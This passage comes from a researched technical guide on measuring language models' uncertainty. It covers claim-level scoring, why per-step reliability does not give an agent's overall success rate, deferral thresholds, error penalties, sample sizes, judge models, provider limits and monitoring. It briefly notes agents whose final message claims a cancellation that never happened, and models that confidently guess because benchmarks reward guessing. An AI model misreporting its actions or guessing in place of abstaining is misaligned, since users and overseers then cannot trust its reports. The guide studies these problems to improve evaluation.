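They also find it awkward to split an answer into claims when the user asks about an invented person. A refusal contains no biographical claims, while a made-up biography assumes that the person exists, and this assumption may not be on the list of claims. In a test with four models and 77 invented names, their own method's AUROC was on average 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the best alternative's. But they designed the score to be low for refusals and to rise with the number of claims, so answer length alone might do well on this test. More than half of the names were slight misspellings such as "Albert Einstan", and a model that responds with facts about Einstein may just have corrected a typo.

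### Scoring a claim by its token probabilities

If the model's token probabilities are available, a program can match each claim to the words that express it in the original answer and multiply their probabilities. However, a low probability suggests an error only if it comes from uncertainty about which fact is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from uncertainty about what to mention next (such as what someone studied or when they graduated) and about which synonym to use, both of which can also lower a word's probability.

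Their method, claim-conditioned probability, tries to remove the other two. It takes the most likely alternatives at each word and uses an entailment model to compare the text containing each alternative with the original. Let $E$ be the words that preserve the original meaning, including the original word itself, and $C$ the words that contradict it. The score for the word is

$$\mathrm{CCP} = \frac{\sum_{k \in E} p_k}{\sum_{k \in E} p_k + \sum_{k \in C} p_k}$$

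Suppose a model writes "She was a doctor", with probabilities of 0.4 for "doctor", 0.1 for "physician", 0.2 for "lawyer" and 0.3 for "mother". "Physician" has the same meaning as "doctor", and the entailment model will probably classify "lawyer" as a contradiction. "Mother" is a different kind of claim that could also be true, so the method leaves it out. The score is (0.4 + 0.1)/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.71, while the plain probability of "doctor" is 0.4. The method multiplies the scores of all the words in the claim, counting function words such as "the" as 1, and flags the claim if the product is too low.

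Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on biographies written by seven models in four languages and reported large improvements over plain probability and other simple scores. In a biography of Madonna, it flagged a wrong number of Grammy Awards, while plain probability flagged a correct claim.

The method still has a weakness, because each probability depends on the text before it. If a model has wrongly written that someone studied in Vienna, it may add "in Austria" with near certainty. The false claim that the person studied in Austria then gets a good score.

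### Looking for the claim in other answers

When token probabilities aren't available, a program can check whether other sampled answers support the claim, as Mohri and Hashimoto's filter does. The simplest score for a claim $s$ is the average probability that each of $m$ other answers $y_j$ entails it:

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)$$

A low score can mean that the other answers contradict the claim or just that they don't mention it. Suppose an entailment model gives a probability of 0.10 to entailment, 0.05 to contradiction and 0.85 to neither. The score above is 0.10, although the other answer hardly addresses the claim. A variant that ignores "neither" gives 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05), or about 0.67.

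More complex methods also split the other answers into claims and compare each claim with its closest match, or build a network that links claims to the answers that support them. Farquhar and colleagues' version of semantic entropy for long texts turns each claim into a question and asks the model that question several times. This avoids omission but requires far more text. With twenty claims and five answers to each question, the model must generate 100 extra answers. Checking the same claims against five sampled biographies requires only five extra texts and 100 entailment checks by a small model.

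The extra effort does not seem to improve results. Bouchard and colleagues compared these methods on several models and datasets, including 400 new questions about science and geography. Checking each claim directly against the full sampled answers worked as well as the more complex methods or better. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring sentences, which often mix several facts. But all these methods measure agreement among the sampled answers, so a false claim that the model repeats in every answer is still scored as fully supported.

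How to combine the scores depends on what they are used for. Suppose nineteen claims each have a 0.98 probability of being right and one has a probability of 0.2. The average, 0.94, is the expected share of right claims, even if errors tend to occur together. The product, 0.14, is the chance that the whole text is right, but only if errors are independent. The claim with the lowest score, 0.2, is the one to check. A program can also delete the lowest-scoring claims, as conformal claim filtering does with a calibrated cut-off. Bouchard and colleagues found such deletions highly effective at making long answers more accurate.

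### Why reliable steps do not give a known success rate

A biography with one false claim may still be useful, but an agent that finds the right flight and books it for the wrong day has failed. An agent's user therefore needs the probability that the whole run succeeds, which can't be calculated from the reliability of the individual steps alone.

Suppose a task takes two steps, each of which succeeds in 90% of runs. If both steps always fail in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed. If they never fail in the same run, 80% succeed. With ten such steps, the failures could all fall in the same tenth of the runs, so that 90% succeed, or each step could fail in a different tenth, so that none do. If the steps are independent, the success rate is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. In general, for $n$ steps that each succeed with probability $p$,

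$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - n(1-p)\bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all succeed}) \;\le\; p$$

Calibrated probabilities for the parts of an answer or run do not determine a calibrated probability for the whole, as in the earlier example of two-token answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show this with two steps that depend on the same fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for each, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But the run succeeds half the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

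Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability that every step succeeds, provided each one is conditional on the success of all earlier steps. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate for long runs because few runs reach the later steps without an error. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 are still free of errors after 50 steps. The calculation also assumes that a failed step ruins the run. An agent that notices a failed search and tries again may succeed more often than its individual steps do.

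Structured prediction, an older kind of prediction in which a model outputs many connected labels, such as the part of speech of every word in a sentence, has the same difficulty. A reader who takes "old" as an adjective in "The old man the boats" will also take "man" as a noun, when it is the verb, so the two errors occur together. Multiplying the accuracies for single words therefore doesn't give the share of perfectly labelled sentences. But because the set of labels is small and fixed, some of these models can calculate the probability of a whole labelling exactly.

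Time-series forecasting is closer to an agent's run, because forecasters often use one day's prediction as an input for the next. If each day's temperature in a ten-day forecast has a 90% chance of falling within its interval, the chance that all ten do is again anywhere from 0 to 90%. Forecasters can simulate thousands of possible ten-day paths and measure past errors separately for forecasts one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. An agent's actions, unlike a weather simulation, change the situation it faces next.

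Lin and colleagues measured how steps depend on each other in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks by moving around and handling objects. They counted a step as right if it did not take the agent further from its goal, according to a planning program that comes with the simulation. For Qwen3.5 (9 billion parameters), multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave an estimate that 49% of runs would be free of errors, but 62% were. For 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The estimates were too low because errors were concentrated in some of the runs.

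Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can overstate the chance that the whole run succeeds, because small exaggerations compound. If a model states 95% confidence for each of four steps that succeed 80% of the time, the product is 0.81, while the true rate under independence is 0.41. In a separate test with chains of four questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers to 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with measurable dependence between errors, Lin and colleagues attribute 0.468 of the error to overconfidence at each step and 0.048 to the dependence.

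### Calibration at checkpoints

Instead of multiplying, Lin and colleagues asked the agent after every step for the probability that the whole run would succeed. They compared each of these forecasts with the final outcome, which requires no labels for individual steps. They tested two models on HotpotQA, where the agent searched for articles and answered within six steps, and two on ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps. In the table, the pooled error is an ECE over all checkpoints. The other columns give average stated confidence minus the actual success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence:

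| Task and model | Runs that succeeded | Pooled error | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were overconfident late in their runs. The figure for Gemini is rough because it comes from only 13 late checkpoints, but the ALFWorld figures come from hundreds of long runs. Part of the explanation is that harder tasks take longer. Easy household tasks took 16 steps on average and nearly always succeeded, while the hardest type took 46 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. A run still going at step 45 will therefore probably fail, but the models did not lower their forecasts enough.

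A pooled figure can hide this because early underconfidence and late overconfidence cancel out, like the opposite errors at the two hospitals in the earlier example. Recalibrating on pooled data reduced Qwen2.5's pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left its late overconfidence almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that used only the step number. They fitted it to the outcomes of other runs, which gives it an advantage in calibration over a model's unadjusted forecasts. The ranking results were mixed. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.56 for the step number, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number, which was no better than chance for Gemini's runs. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.53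 for Qwen3.5's stated confidence.

Llama 3.1's AUROC on ALFWorld was 0.29, so runs with higher forecasts tended to fail more often. This is probably because its average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 early on to more than 0.8 at the end, while the success rate of the remaining runs fell, as the table shows. Recalibration reduced its pooled error to almost zero, but only by making every forecast nearly the same, so the forecasts were useless for deciding which runs to stop.

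Confidence in single actions was no better as a warning. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. Both models' stated confidence in that action averaged about 0.85. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but no more than 10% of these runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent on repairs. Harder tasks probably also cause more errors, so the early error may not be the only reason these runs failed.

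These long runs come from one simulation and two fairly small models, but overconfidence late in the run appeared in all four tests. This is good evidence against judging an agent's confidence by a single pooled figure.

### Using single-answer methods on whole runs

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested whether methods designed for single answers can predict if a whole run will succeed. Their four datasets contain 50 to 200 tasks each. One tests sequences of tool calls, and the others simulate customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with a second language model playing the customer. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3, attempted each task once at temperature 0. For the methods that measure agreement, each model made three more runs at temperature 0.7.

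The table averages the AUROC over combinations of model and dataset, using the best score of each kind for each combination:

| Kind of score | Extra runs | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Asking the model whether the run succeeded | 0 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between final messages | 3 | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between actions | 3 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
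| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |

Picking each kind's best score after seeing the results favours kinds with more scores. There were four scores for agreement between actions but only one for agreement between outcomes, so the small gap between them is weak evidence that one kind is better. Asking the model takes only one extra call, and its average AUROC fell between those of the other two.

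Agreement between final messages did worst, probably because an agent can write "Your booking has been cancelled" whether or not it cancelled anything. One of the better scores measures the overlap between the types of action used in two runs. If one run used the tools for look-up, cancellation and refund, and another used only look-up and cancellation, they share two of three tools and the score is 0.67. This score leaves out the details of each action, so a refund of 10 euros counts the same as one of 1,000 euros. The judge model takes both full transcripts as input and classifies their outcomes as the same or different.

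No method worked well for every model and dataset. For Qwen3.5 on the telecoms tasks, averaging the sequence probability over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.73, while using only the first turn gave 0.23. Asking the model for a true-or-false verdict gave 0.75 to 0.85 on the tool-calling dataset but 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks. Judged agreement reached 0.87 for Qwen3.5 on the airline tasks but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks. Only 11% of those GPT-4o-mini runs succeeded, so the judge was mostly comparing failed runs with each other. Many of these figures are imprecise because they depend on few runs. On the airline tasks, for example, four of the five models had only 10 to 13 runs in whichever group was smaller, successes or failures.

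Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, also found that sequence probability can be higher for failed runs than for successful ones. With Qwen3.5 (27 billion parameters), sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on shop tasks, while stated confidence was close to chance on both. Reversing the score would have helped here, but a developer would need labelled runs from the same task and model to know that.

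In failed runs, Ma and colleagues found that the steps that looked riskiest were spread over the whole run instead of near the end. Their method, RUPA, links steps that seem to depend on each other, such as repeated actions or replies to an error message, and passes uncertainty along those links. Averaged over three benchmarks, its AUROC for the same model was 0.66, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative. For two other models, the gain was only about 0.02. Bouchard and Chauhan tried simpler ways of carrying uncertainty from step to step, which did worse on the customer service tasks than the last turn's sequence probability alone.

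Looking beyond the final answer helped more when several agents discussed a question. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on exam, maths and programming questions, using groups of agents that revised their answers after reading one another's. For GPT-4o mini, the sequence probability of the final answer predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.62. Averaging the log sequence probability over every agent's messages raised this to 0.71, and giving more weight to revisions based on confident agents' answers raised it to 0.74. These scores require no extra model calls. However, sequence probability falls with length, so some of the gain may come from harder questions leading to longer discussions.

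### When a run cannot be repeated

Measuring agreement takes more compute as runs get longer. If a run takes 50 model calls, three more runs add 150. Sampling ten alternatives at every step of the original run takes 500 calls, and comparing their meanings takes more compute still.

Comparing repeated runs to estimate an agent's uncertainty is also difficult when its actions have lasting effects. An agent that has cancelled a booking cannot cancel it again, so a second run would start from a different situation and probably take different actions. The runs would differ because the booking had changed, not because the agent was uncertain. Repeating a task that sends an email or makes a payment would also send the email or make the payment twice.

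Benchmarks avoid this by resetting a simulated database before each run. Companies can do the same with a test copy of their own systems, but the copy doesn't include the people the agent deals with. Bouchard and Chauhan used a simulated customer, whose replies could differ between runs as the agent's messages changed. Their agreement scores therefore measured the variability of the agent and customer together.

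A safer option is to keep the conversation fixed and sample several possible next actions without carrying them out. Bouchard and Chauhan tried this with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, but the AUROC was at most 0.59. An agent may choose the same next action every time and still fail because of what happens several steps later. Comparing complete runs can capture those later differences, but the result comes too late to stop a payment the agent has already made.

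## What can be claimed about a deployed model

An insurance company might use a classifier to sort incoming letters by department and a text assistant to answer customers' questions about their policies. Before letting either model act without human review, the company has to define what counts as an error, choose how confident the model must be to act alone, and test it at that threshold. It then has to keep checking the model while it is in use. The steps are the same for both models, but most are harder for the assistant.

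### Defining an error

The classifier makes an error when it sends a letter to a different department than an experienced clerk would. But if two clerks disagree about 3% of letters, an error rate below 1% means little until they agree on a rule for those letters.

The assistant needs a longer definition of a wrong answer. An answer might state the right amount of cover but omit an exclusion that applies to the customer. The company could count an answer as wrong if it contains a false statement about the policy or omits a condition that would change what the customer should do. The company also has to decide whether "that depends on your policy" counts as an answer or a refusal, because this affects the error rate among answers.

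Sometimes graders can't tell from the text alone whether an answer is wrong. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* gives the example of a question about what to do when a pig is stuck in a pipe. In the oil and gas industry, a pig is a device for inspecting pipelines, so advice on rescuing an animal would be wrong there, although it might be right on a farm. Graders therefore need to know who asked and in what setting.

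### When to answer and when to defer

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough and otherwise passing the case on. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for character recognition in the 1950s. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, an error costs $c_e$ and passing the case to a person costs $c_d$. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_e$, so answering is cheaper when

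$$(1-p)\,c_e < c_d, \quad\text{which gives}\quad p > 1 - \frac{c_d}{c_e}$$

If an error costs the insurer 50 euros and a clerk's time costs 5 euros per case, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. An answer with a 95% chance of being right costs 2.50 euros on average, which is less than the clerk, while one with an 80% chance costs 10 euros.

This assumes that the clerk is always right. If the clerk is wrong in 3% of cases, deferring costs 5 + 0.03 × 50 = 6.50 euros, and the threshold falls to 87%.

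The same rule works for a regressor once the company has defined an error. Suppose a model estimates car repair costs, and an estimate counts as wrong if it is off by more than 400 euros. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 euros, the estimate has a 95% chance of being close enough, so the company can use it without review. With a standard deviation of 300 euros, the chance is only 82%, and a person should look at the car.

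A system can defer without involving a person. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use uncertainty to decide when a model should correct itself, call a tool or look for more information. Each of these actions has its own drawbacks and therefore its own threshold.

Chow's rule needs a calibrated probability. If the classifier's predictions at 93% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the company pays 10 euros per letter in errors to save 5 euros of a clerk's time. To apply the rule to semantic entropy, the company first has to use labelled cases to map entropy to accuracy.

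Suppose the company grades 1,000 of the assistant's answers and gets these results:

| Semantic entropy | Share of answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 60% | 97% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20% | 91% |
| Above 0.4 | 20% | 78% |

The assistant should answer when the entropy is 0.4 or lower and defer when it is higher. Each answer in the last group costs 11 euros on average, more than twice as much as a clerk. A company that looked only at the average accuracy over all three groups, which is 92%, might let the assistant answer everything.

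### Why models guess when they could abstain

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Since an error scores the same as a deferral, Chow's threshold is zero and a model should always guess to maximize its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason language models still produce plausible falsehoods, often called hallucinations. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for answering "I don't know".

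Their remedy is a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, an answer with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1-p)L$ on average. This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for an error is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At 90%, "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a right answer, and an error scores 10 points less. This matches the insurer's costs, where an error is ten times as expensive as a deferral.

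Many school exams already penalise wrong answers, and some earlier tests of language models did too, usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. Developers could then test whether a model adjusts its behaviour to the stated confidence threshold, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. For example, a model should be right on between 50% and 75% of the questions that it answers at a threshold of 50% but declines at 75%. This test doesn't require a probability for every possible wording of an answer.

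Kalai and colleagues also explain why models would make things up even if nobody graded them this way. A base model learns to imitate its training text, and some facts in that text, such as an ordinary person's birthday, follow no pattern. The share of such facts that appear exactly once estimates how many are missing from the text, much as species seen once are used to estimate how many remain unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model that hasn't learned a birthday spreads its probability over many dates but still writes one of them. Calibration therefore doesn't prevent false answers unless the model can also abstain.

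The mathematics of the penalty is simple and hard to dispute. It is less certain how much of current models' guessing comes from benchmarks, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them.

### What four models did on factual questions

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how grading affects the choice between a model with a simple safeguard and the same model without it. They ran four models at default settings on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice and then checked whether the answers were consistent. It returned the first answer if they were and abstained if they were not.

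The published scores, with and without a penalty of 1 point, make it possible to work out how often each model was right, wrong or silent. Because of rounding, these percentages could be off by a point or two:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
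| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also removed some right answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check improved every model's score.

Stating the penalty also helped on its own. GPT-5's score with a 1-point penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question explained how the answer would be graded. But the models remained overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher.

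Even with the check, the answers the models gave were right only 63% to 87% of the time. At the insurer's costs, even 87% accuracy means errors cost an average of 6.50 euros per answer, so sending all these questions to a clerk would be cheaper. The insurer's assistant might do better, because it could look up the customer's policy, while SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts. Newer models may also do better than these four, which date from 2025.

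The table also shows why a published hallucination rate needs a definition. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30% of all questions wrongly, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 28%. Claude declined a third of the questions, though, so its error rate among those it answered was 45%, while Gemini's was still 28%. A customer who sees only answers will care more about the error rate among answers, but a model can lower it by declining nearly everything. Anyone comparing models therefore needs both that rate and the share of questions answered.

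### How many cases a low error rate needs

Suppose the insurer tests the classifier on 300 letters above the confidence threshold and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $\epsilon$ and the letters are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-\epsilon)^{300}$. It falls to 5% when

$$\epsilon = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

Any error rate above 1% would make a clean test even less likely, so the insurer can claim with 95% statistical confidence that the rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below $\epsilon$ with the same confidence, the insurer needs about $3/\epsilon$ test cases without an error, or about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%.

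A single error weakens the claim considerably:

| Errors in 300 cases | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

Only cases that the model would handle itself count towards the 300. If it defers 40% of letters, the company has to collect about 500.

The cases must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 tests of the assistant, but if it always gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, they count as only 30 cases. Thirty cases without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below 9.5%.

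The insurer should also fix the model, the prompt and the threshold before the test. Suppose it tries 20 prompts that all have a true error rate of 1%, each on its own 300 cases. Each prompt has a 5% chance of making no errors, so there is a 63% chance that at least one makes none. If the insurer reports only that one, its claim deserves much less than 95% confidence. The insurer can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and testing it on another.

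This holds whether the output is a label, a number or a text. For example, if 300 independent repair estimates are all within 400 euros of the final bill, then probably fewer than about 1% of such estimates are off by more than that.

### When a language model does the grading

A clerk can check 300 letters in a few hours. Checking 300 answers against the policies takes longer, so the company may want to use a judge model. But the judge also makes mistakes, and when the assistant's error rate is this low, the judge's mistakes can outnumber the assistant's.

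Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 2% of right answers and detects 70% of wrong ones. If 1% of the assistant's answers are wrong, the judge rejects

$$0.99 \times 0.02 + 0.01 \times 0.70 = 2.7\%$$

or about eight of 300 answers. Six of those are actually right. If the assistant makes no errors at all, the judge still rejects about six. The count varies by two or three from one sample to the next, so the test can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from a perfect record.

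People can review the eight rejected answers and clear the false alarms, but this doesn't reveal wrong answers that the judge approved. To show that fewer than 1% of approved answers are wrong, people would have to check about 300 randomly chosen approved answers and find no errors. This takes as much work as grading 300 answers without a judge. A judge model is more useful for measuring higher error rates or deciding which answers people should check first.

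If the judge makes the same mistake as the assistant, for example about how an exclusion works, the test might find no errors in 300 or 3,000 answers, no matter how many customers ask about that exclusion.

### What providers allow

The insurer can use any method for estimating uncertainty if it runs its own classifier or an open-weight language model. With a commercial model, the choice of methods depends on what the provider returns.

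According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers in late 2026 can request token probabilities or set the temperature only if they turn reasoning off. Reasoning can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. The insurer therefore can't use sequence probability, perplexity or token entropy with OpenAI's strongest models. It could still compare sampled answers, ask the model for its confidence or use an external calibrator. It could also get probabilities from one of the other models by turning reasoning off, but they would apply to answers written without reasoning, which may be right less often.

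On OpenAI's forum, developers have described several practical problems with token probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread from January 2026, one developer wanted to use them as confidence scores for classification labels but reported getting an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed format. In *Evaluate confidence on GPT-5 response*, another had calculated confidence from perplexity with GPT-4 and found that GPT-5 was better at the task but didn't return the probabilities. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that one user's requests for token probabilities from GPT-5.2 began to fail in March 2026, though they had worked a few days earlier. Other developers found that some models returned the probability of the chosen token but produced a server error when asked for several alternatives.

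Google's models may have similar problems. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user of Google's developer forum complained that access to Gemini's token probabilities had come and gone over nearly a year. These are individual reports, and some of the faults may have been temporary, but the reports show that a company can lose its confidence score without changing anything in its own system.

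### What repeated sampling costs

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a price of 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. A question with 2,000 tokens of policy text and a 1,000-token reply costs

$$2{,}000 \times \frac{10}{10^6} + 1{,}000 \times \frac{50}{10^6} = 0.07 \text{ dollars}$$

Generating ten more answers to estimate semantic entropy costs another $0.70. Input that the provider has already stored costs a tenth of the normal price, which reduces the extra cost to about $0.52. The saving is small because most of the cost is for output.

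This is still much cheaper than a clerk. But if the model generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning and text for each answer, ten more answers cost about 10 dollars, roughly twice the clerk's 5 euros. For such questions, sending every case to a person would be cheaper than measuring the model's uncertainty this way. Batch processing halves the price, but it suits later audits better than live replies to customers.

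Hayes and colleagues likewise estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a normal answer. Their external calibrator avoids this extra computation.

### When the provider changes the model

A threshold is valid for one model, one prompt and one mix of questions. The company controls all changes to its own classifier, but a provider can replace the language model behind the assistant.

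The model name in a program doesn't always refer to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that requests for "gpt-5.6" go to GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, the only version OpenAI listed in October 2026 had no date in its name. Dated versions are safer, but they eventually get shut down. OpenAI plans to shut down the version of GPT-5.1 dated 13 November 2025 on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later.

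Hayes and colleagues' results suggest how such a change affects a threshold. They applied their calibrator to four open-weight models whose answers were not in its training data. It still ranked the answers well (AUROC 0.79 to 0.83), but its ECE was 0.21 to 0.30. Refitting the scale on 100 marked answers from each model reduced the ECE to between 0.05 and 0.08. After a model change, a score may therefore still identify the riskiest answers, but a score of 90% no longer means a 90% chance that the answer is correct.

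A hundred marked answers can be enough to refit the scale, but supporting the old claim of an error rate below 1% requires about 300 new answers without an error. A company that expects to change models twice a year should budget for this test each time. OpenAI also advises developers to try new models on representative tasks before switching.

### Monitoring after launch

Even if the model stays the same, customers may start asking about a new product or a recent storm. Someone usually notices the classifier's errors, because a department that receives the wrong letter sends it on. The assistant's errors are harder to notice, since a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain.

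The insurer therefore needs to check a random sample of the assistant's answers, including confident ones. Suppose people check 100 answers every two weeks and raise an alarm if they find four or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a false alarm occurs in about 2% of two-week periods. If the rate rises to 5%, the chance of an alarm is 74% in the first period and 93% within two. Smaller increases take longer to detect.

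Some warning signs are visible without grading any answers. If the assistant used to defer 20% of questions and suddenly defers 8%, either the questions have become easier or its confidence scores have changed. An unchanged share is weaker evidence that the assistant is performing as before, because accuracy can fall while the scores stay the same. DNV also cites research in which attackers manipulated a language model's uncertainty measures without affecting its main outputs, so checking the answers alone would not have revealed the manipulation.

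### What regulators and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it throughout their use. In the instructions, providers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics they used. The article doesn't prescribe a metric or require a confidence score for each output.

A classifier's accuracy on labelled cases is easy to define and test. For free text, an accuracy percentage depends on what counts as an error, who graded the answers and how many questions the model declined. If a provider states an accuracy of 95% without this information, users will have little idea what the figure means.

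Standards bodies have also done more for classifiers. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification, covers how to measure the performance of machine learning classifiers. Its measures apply to a text assistant only after someone has sorted the answers into right and wrong, which is the difficult part. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls for standard benchmarks and guidelines for individual industries. It also notes that most calibration methods work best on structured tasks such as multiple-choice and factual questions.

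The US Food and Drug Administration allows makers of AI medical devices to submit a plan for future changes to a model, including how they will test each change. This suits a manufacturer that trains its own classifier. A manufacturer that relies on another company's language model may not know what will change or when, so it would need an agreement with the provider or a version that stays fixed.

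### Claims that evidence can support

The table gives an example of a supportable claim for each kind of output and a stronger claim that the same evidence would not support. All the claims assume that new cases resemble the tested ones and that the model and prompt stay the same.

| Output | Supportable claim | Evidence needed | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Fewer than 1% of automatically sorted letters go to the wrong department | About 300 independent letters above the threshold, with no errors | The error rate is below 1% for every department |
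| Number | At least 90% of intervals contain the true value | Held-out cases with known values, used to set the width of the intervals | This particular interval has a 90% chance of being right |
| Short answer | At least 95% of the answers given are right, and the assistant answers 80% of questions | People's grades for a random sample of answers, and a count of deferred questions | An answer is true because all the samples agree |
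| Long answer | At least 80% of filtered answers contain no false claim, and the filter keeps 70% of claims on average | Answers with every claim checked, and a count of deleted claims | The remaining text is complete |
| Agent run | At least 85% of runs on this type of task succeed | Complete runs in a test copy of the real system, with a check of what the agent actually changed | A run will succeed because the agent was confident at every step |
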